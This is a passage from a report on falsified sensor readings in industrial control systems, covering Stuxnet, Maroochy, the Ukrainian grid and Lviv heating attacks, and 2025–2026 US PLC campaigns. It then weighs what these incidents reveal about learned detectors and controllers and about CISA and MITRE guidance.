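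According to Langner, the attackers probably wanted centrifuges to wear out early, because destroying hundreds at once would have led Iranian engineers to the cause. In 2009 the attackers switched to a simpler version that changed the centrifuges' speed and hid itself less well. Researchers discovered that version in 2010, and it still contained the older code. Langner thinks the older version might never have been found without this oversight.

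The damage Stuxnet caused is uncertain. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) used international inspectors' reports to show that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, out of a peak of 8,692. Up to 10% of these centrifuges broke in a normal year, but this many failures in a few months was more than expected. Albright and colleagues call Stuxnet a reasonable but unproven explanation. They could not confirm that the plant used the motor equipment the malware looked for. Iran's president admitted that software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges, while the head of its atomic agency said that Iran had stopped the malware before it did harm.

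Their evidence concerns the later attack on the centrifuges' speed. Langner describes the 21-second loop in the older, pressure-based version. It is unknown whether that version damaged anything.

### Later incidents

Most attacks on plants do not need false readings. An attacker can send commands directly, block the operators' view of the plant, or encrypt the plant's computers and demand a ransom. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods, shows roughly how common each kind is. In the April 2025 version, *Manipulation of View* (2020) listed two examples of attackers falsifying what operators see, Stuxnet and the malware Industroyer. *Loss of View* (2020), which covers cases where operators can no longer see the plant's condition, lists nine examples, six of them from before 2025. One of the six is the ransomware infection at the aluminium producer Norsk Hydro, which forced the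 company to run production by hand.

The table lists the incidents after Stuxnet that bear most on false readings, along with an older one from Australia.

| Incident | Operators' information | Reported consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Maroochy sewage system, Australia, 2000 | False data sent to the central computer | Sewage spills |
| Ukrainian grid, 2015 | No false readings listed | Attackers opened breakers remotely, causing blackouts |
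| Ukrainian grid, 2016 (Industroyer) | Malware could send false status reports | Malware opened breakers |
| District heating in Lviv, Ukraine, 2024 | Monitoring lost; controllers reported cold water as hot | Heating stopped |
| Polish energy facilities, December 2025 | Communications and view lost | Damaged control equipment |
| US water, energy and local government, from March 2026 | Data on displays manipulated; alarms disabled | Disruption and, in some cases, financial loss |
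| US water utilities, July 2026 | Monitoring lost | Loss of pressure, flooding |

Attackers caused the blackouts in Ukraine by sending commands. MITRE ATT&CK's *Manipulation of Control* (2020) lists both cases as unauthorised operation of circuit breakers. Industroyer's false status reports could have misled operators about the relays that protect the grid, but the catalogue describes what the malware was able to do, not what anyone in the control room saw.

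Maroochy is a clearer example. MITRE ATT&CK's *Unauthorized Message* (2026), an entry on falsified reports from field equipment, listed it as the only case when last revised in October 2026. The attacker sent false data and instructions by radio to pumping stations and the central computer. Idaho National Laboratory's *CyOTE Case Study Maroochy* (2025) classifies the false reports as a means of evasion.

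SecurityWeek, citing the security company Dragos, reports that in a January 2024 attack in Lviv, attackers first removed the controllers' monitoring functions, so operators could no longer see what was happening. They then made the controllers report that the water was hot when it was cold, so the system stopped heating it. The controllers were ordinary ones, but a learned controller that relied on the same temperature reading would probably also have stopped the heating.

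The attackers made little attempt at stealth. The loss of monitoring was itself a warning, and residents would soon notice cold radiators. *FrostyGoop. A second look at the Lviv heating incident*, a page by the security vendor Trout, reports that Dragos describes a sophisticated attack linked to a state, while the industry group SCADASEC, citing Ukrainian sources, considers it a smaller and contested event.

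The most serious recent report of manipulated displays comes from seven US agencies. *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (FBI, 2026, updated in July) describes a campaign against PLCs connected to the internet. The attackers manipulated data on operators' displays and disabled shutdown and alarm functions, so plants could become unsafe without warning to the operators. In one case, the altered control program kept the equipment working but overrode the instructions that held it within safe limits. A safety rule stored in the same controller as the normal program therefore gives little protection once an attacker can change that controller, whereas a separate float switch would still work.

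The agencies do not describe the false data, so it could have been plausible values or obvious nonsense. MITRE lists the same campaign under loss of view and adds only that the changes may disrupt what operators see. The difference matters for detection because a plausible but false tank level is much harder to spot than a frozen or defaced screen. In an earlier campaign, which began in November 2023, the tampering was obvious because a group with Iranian ties replaced the picture on the control panels with its own.

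The attacks of July 2026 were cruder. The FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency report in *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) that attackers locked water utilities in at least seven states out of their controllers. Some utilities lost pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes, and some had flooding. The notice does not name the attackers. In Minnesota alone, the attacks affected more than 30 water systems, according to state officials quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

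### What the incidents can show about detectors

None of these reports mentions a learned detector catching or missing an attack, or a learned controller acting on false readings. This is weak evidence that no such incident has occurred.

Incidents become public slowly and incompletely. CISA did not give a national figure for July until late August, when it said more than 100 exposed water systems had been targeted, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). The number of victims of the campaign that manipulated displays was still unconfirmed when CSIS published *The Iranian Cyber Threat to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*. Well-hidden falsification is the least likely to be reported, because the operator may blame the damage on worn equipment. That would have been a natural mistake at Natanz, where centrifuges often broke.

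If each incident involving a learned controller had a one in ten chance of becoming public, independently of the others, there would be a 35% chance that none of the first ten became public. The true reporting rate is unknown. Few plants use learned controllers, so there may also have been no incidents to report. The public record is not enough to tell whether incidents went unreported or never occurred.

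The known cases are a biased sample because someone noticed each of them, so they may make falsification look cruder and easier to detect than it is. The reports also omit the plants' readings from before and during the attacks, so researchers cannot check how often a residual test or a trained detector would have raised an alarm. Recordings from test plants remain the main evidence on detection rates.

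The incidents call into question one assumption of resilient estimation, that compromising one sensor does not compromise others. At Natanz and in Lviv, the attackers took over controllers and could falsify any readings that passed through them, so the relevant count is the number of controllers an attacker can take over. The July attacks suggest that even this number can overstate a defender's redundancy. The FBI notes that third parties had provided several victims with similar network setups, so a method that worked on one utility could work on another.

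### The threat in 2026

In NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), five US agencies warn that attackers are using AI-generated scripts to find and probe poorly protected Siemens controllers. The agencies assess that the attackers are doing reconnaissance and preparing for disruption. The most targeted sectors include energy, water, chemicals and manufacturing. The advisory came out on 19 August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026).

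The agencies report no falsified readings in this campaign. The campaign is relevant here because the attackers can read the controllers' data and programs, and in the Iranian-linked campaign they copied program files. A control program reveals part of how a plant works, such as its set points and safety limits, but not a full model of it. The agencies write that AI greatly reduces the expertise and time needed to develop attack tools. Their warning is about access to controllers, and they do not discuss whether AI also makes it easier to produce false readings that fit a plant's physics.

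Benny Czarny, who heads the security company OPSWAT, told Infosecurity Magazine that the answer was "not simply better AI detection" but closing the attackers' routes to critical systems. This is hard to dispute for the attacks of 2026, because most of the affected controllers were reachable from the internet, and a detector for subtle falsification would not have helped a utility that was locked out of its equipment.

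Survey figures also suggest that incidents are increasing. *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) summarises a poll of nearly 700 professionals by the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation.

| SANS survey result | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations with at least one incident in the past year | 22% | 34% |
| Respondents who said an incident affected safety | 8% | 13% |

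Ransomware and stolen or shared login credentials were the most common types, at 31% each. Muncaster gives no figure for falsified readings. The survey covers only what organisations noticed, and only 13% claimed they could see every stage of an attack across their office and plant systems. Part of the increase could therefore come from better detection, and the true level could be higher in both years.

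### How widely operators use trained models

Trained models are more common in monitoring than in control, but the figures are imprecise. In the SANS survey, 33% of organisations were deploying AI or automation tools to make up for staff shortages, and real-time detection of threats and anomalies was the most common investment, at 42%. These figures probably overstate the use of the detectors discussed in earlier sections, because "automation tools" need not contain a trained model and threat detection often means monitoring network traffic. A traffic monitor can miss a changed value, as Hoque and colleagues found with message headers.

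CISA and its eight partner agencies mix established applications with potential ones in their examples, and give no count of either. They report that equipment vendors are building models into their devices, for example to predict how a grid's frequency will change. An operator may therefore be running a trained model without having chosen to adopt one. The agencies advise operators to require vendors to disclose such features in their contracts, and to keep the ability to switch them off.

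Published examples of direct control by a trained model are much rarer. The learned controllers for grids and water networks in the previous section ran only in simulation, and the hotel cooling policy was only advisory. The clearest cases of trained policies moving valves directly are still those at the chemical plant in Japan and the gas plant in Saudi Arabia.

These are published examples. Operators have little reason to publish how they control their plants, so the real number of learned controllers could be considerably higher. This also makes the lack of incidents harder to interpret, since nobody outside the industry knows how many learned controllers have been exposed to an attack.

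### What official guidance asks for

CISA and its partners published voluntary guidance in December 2025. They note that international technical standards for AI mostly address office computing rather than plants, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that critical infrastructure requires.

The agencies advise operators to check a model's output against other sources, such as separate vibration or temperature sensors, voltage readings, or what staff see and hear. This agrees with the theory on protected meters, but the agencies do not specify how many extra sensors are enough or how independent they should be. A second temperature sensor wired to the same controller would not have helped in Lviv if the attackers could falsify both readings.

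MITRE's recommendations cover part of this gap. It advises operators to authenticate messages between devices and to check data from the main communication channel against a separate one. Authentication stops an attacker from altering a reading in transit, and would address the false radio messages at Maroochy. It would not have stopped Stuxnet, because a controller that an attacker has taken over can send false values with a valid signature. A separate channel also helps in that case, provided that it carries readings from a separate sensor.

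The agencies ask for human involvement in critical decisions and advise caution with models that influence control directly, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. Where a model changes the control logic, they recommend safety limits or independent sensors that bring in a person at predetermined points. They also consider large language models unsuitable for safety decisions. However, a person who approves every command while looking at a replayed display has no better information than the model, and the operators at Natanz would have been in this position. The agencies also recommend training operators to verify outputs by other means, which is more useful than approval alone.

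Two further recommendations would help fill the gaps in the public record. The agencies want operators to log the inputs and outputs of AI components so that investigators can reconstruct decisions. These logs would contain the false readings and the detector's response to them, evidence missing from the published reports. Operators would have to share the logs and store them where the attacker could not change them. The agencies also tell operators to learn how often a model raises false alarms and compare this with how often real problems occur. In the SWaT example, that comparison showed that almost all alarms in a rarely attacked plant would be false.

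The same logs and training archives are valuable to attackers. The agencies warn that a central store of operating data could help someone plan a more targeted attack, and that a model trained on process measurements may retain information about those measurements. They recommend sending data out of the plant network to the model without giving the model permanent access to the plant.

The guidance calls for a fallback to conventional automation or manual operation when the model's performance or safety drops below set thresholds. This works if the failure is visible. But a threshold based on a falsified reading may never trigger, as with the drifting tank, so an independent measurement or a person who has noticed something wrong has to trigger the fallback.

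Manual operation can also be difficult. In the July attacks, the harm to each utility depended partly on whether it could switch to manual control, and the FBI urges utilities to practise doing so. In the SANS survey, only 15% of respondents were fully confident that they could run critical operations by hand for more than 48 hours, and 40% did not know. CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills they need to operate manually. Staff who take over also need genuine readings, from local gauges or direct inspection, because false readings mislead people as well as controllers.
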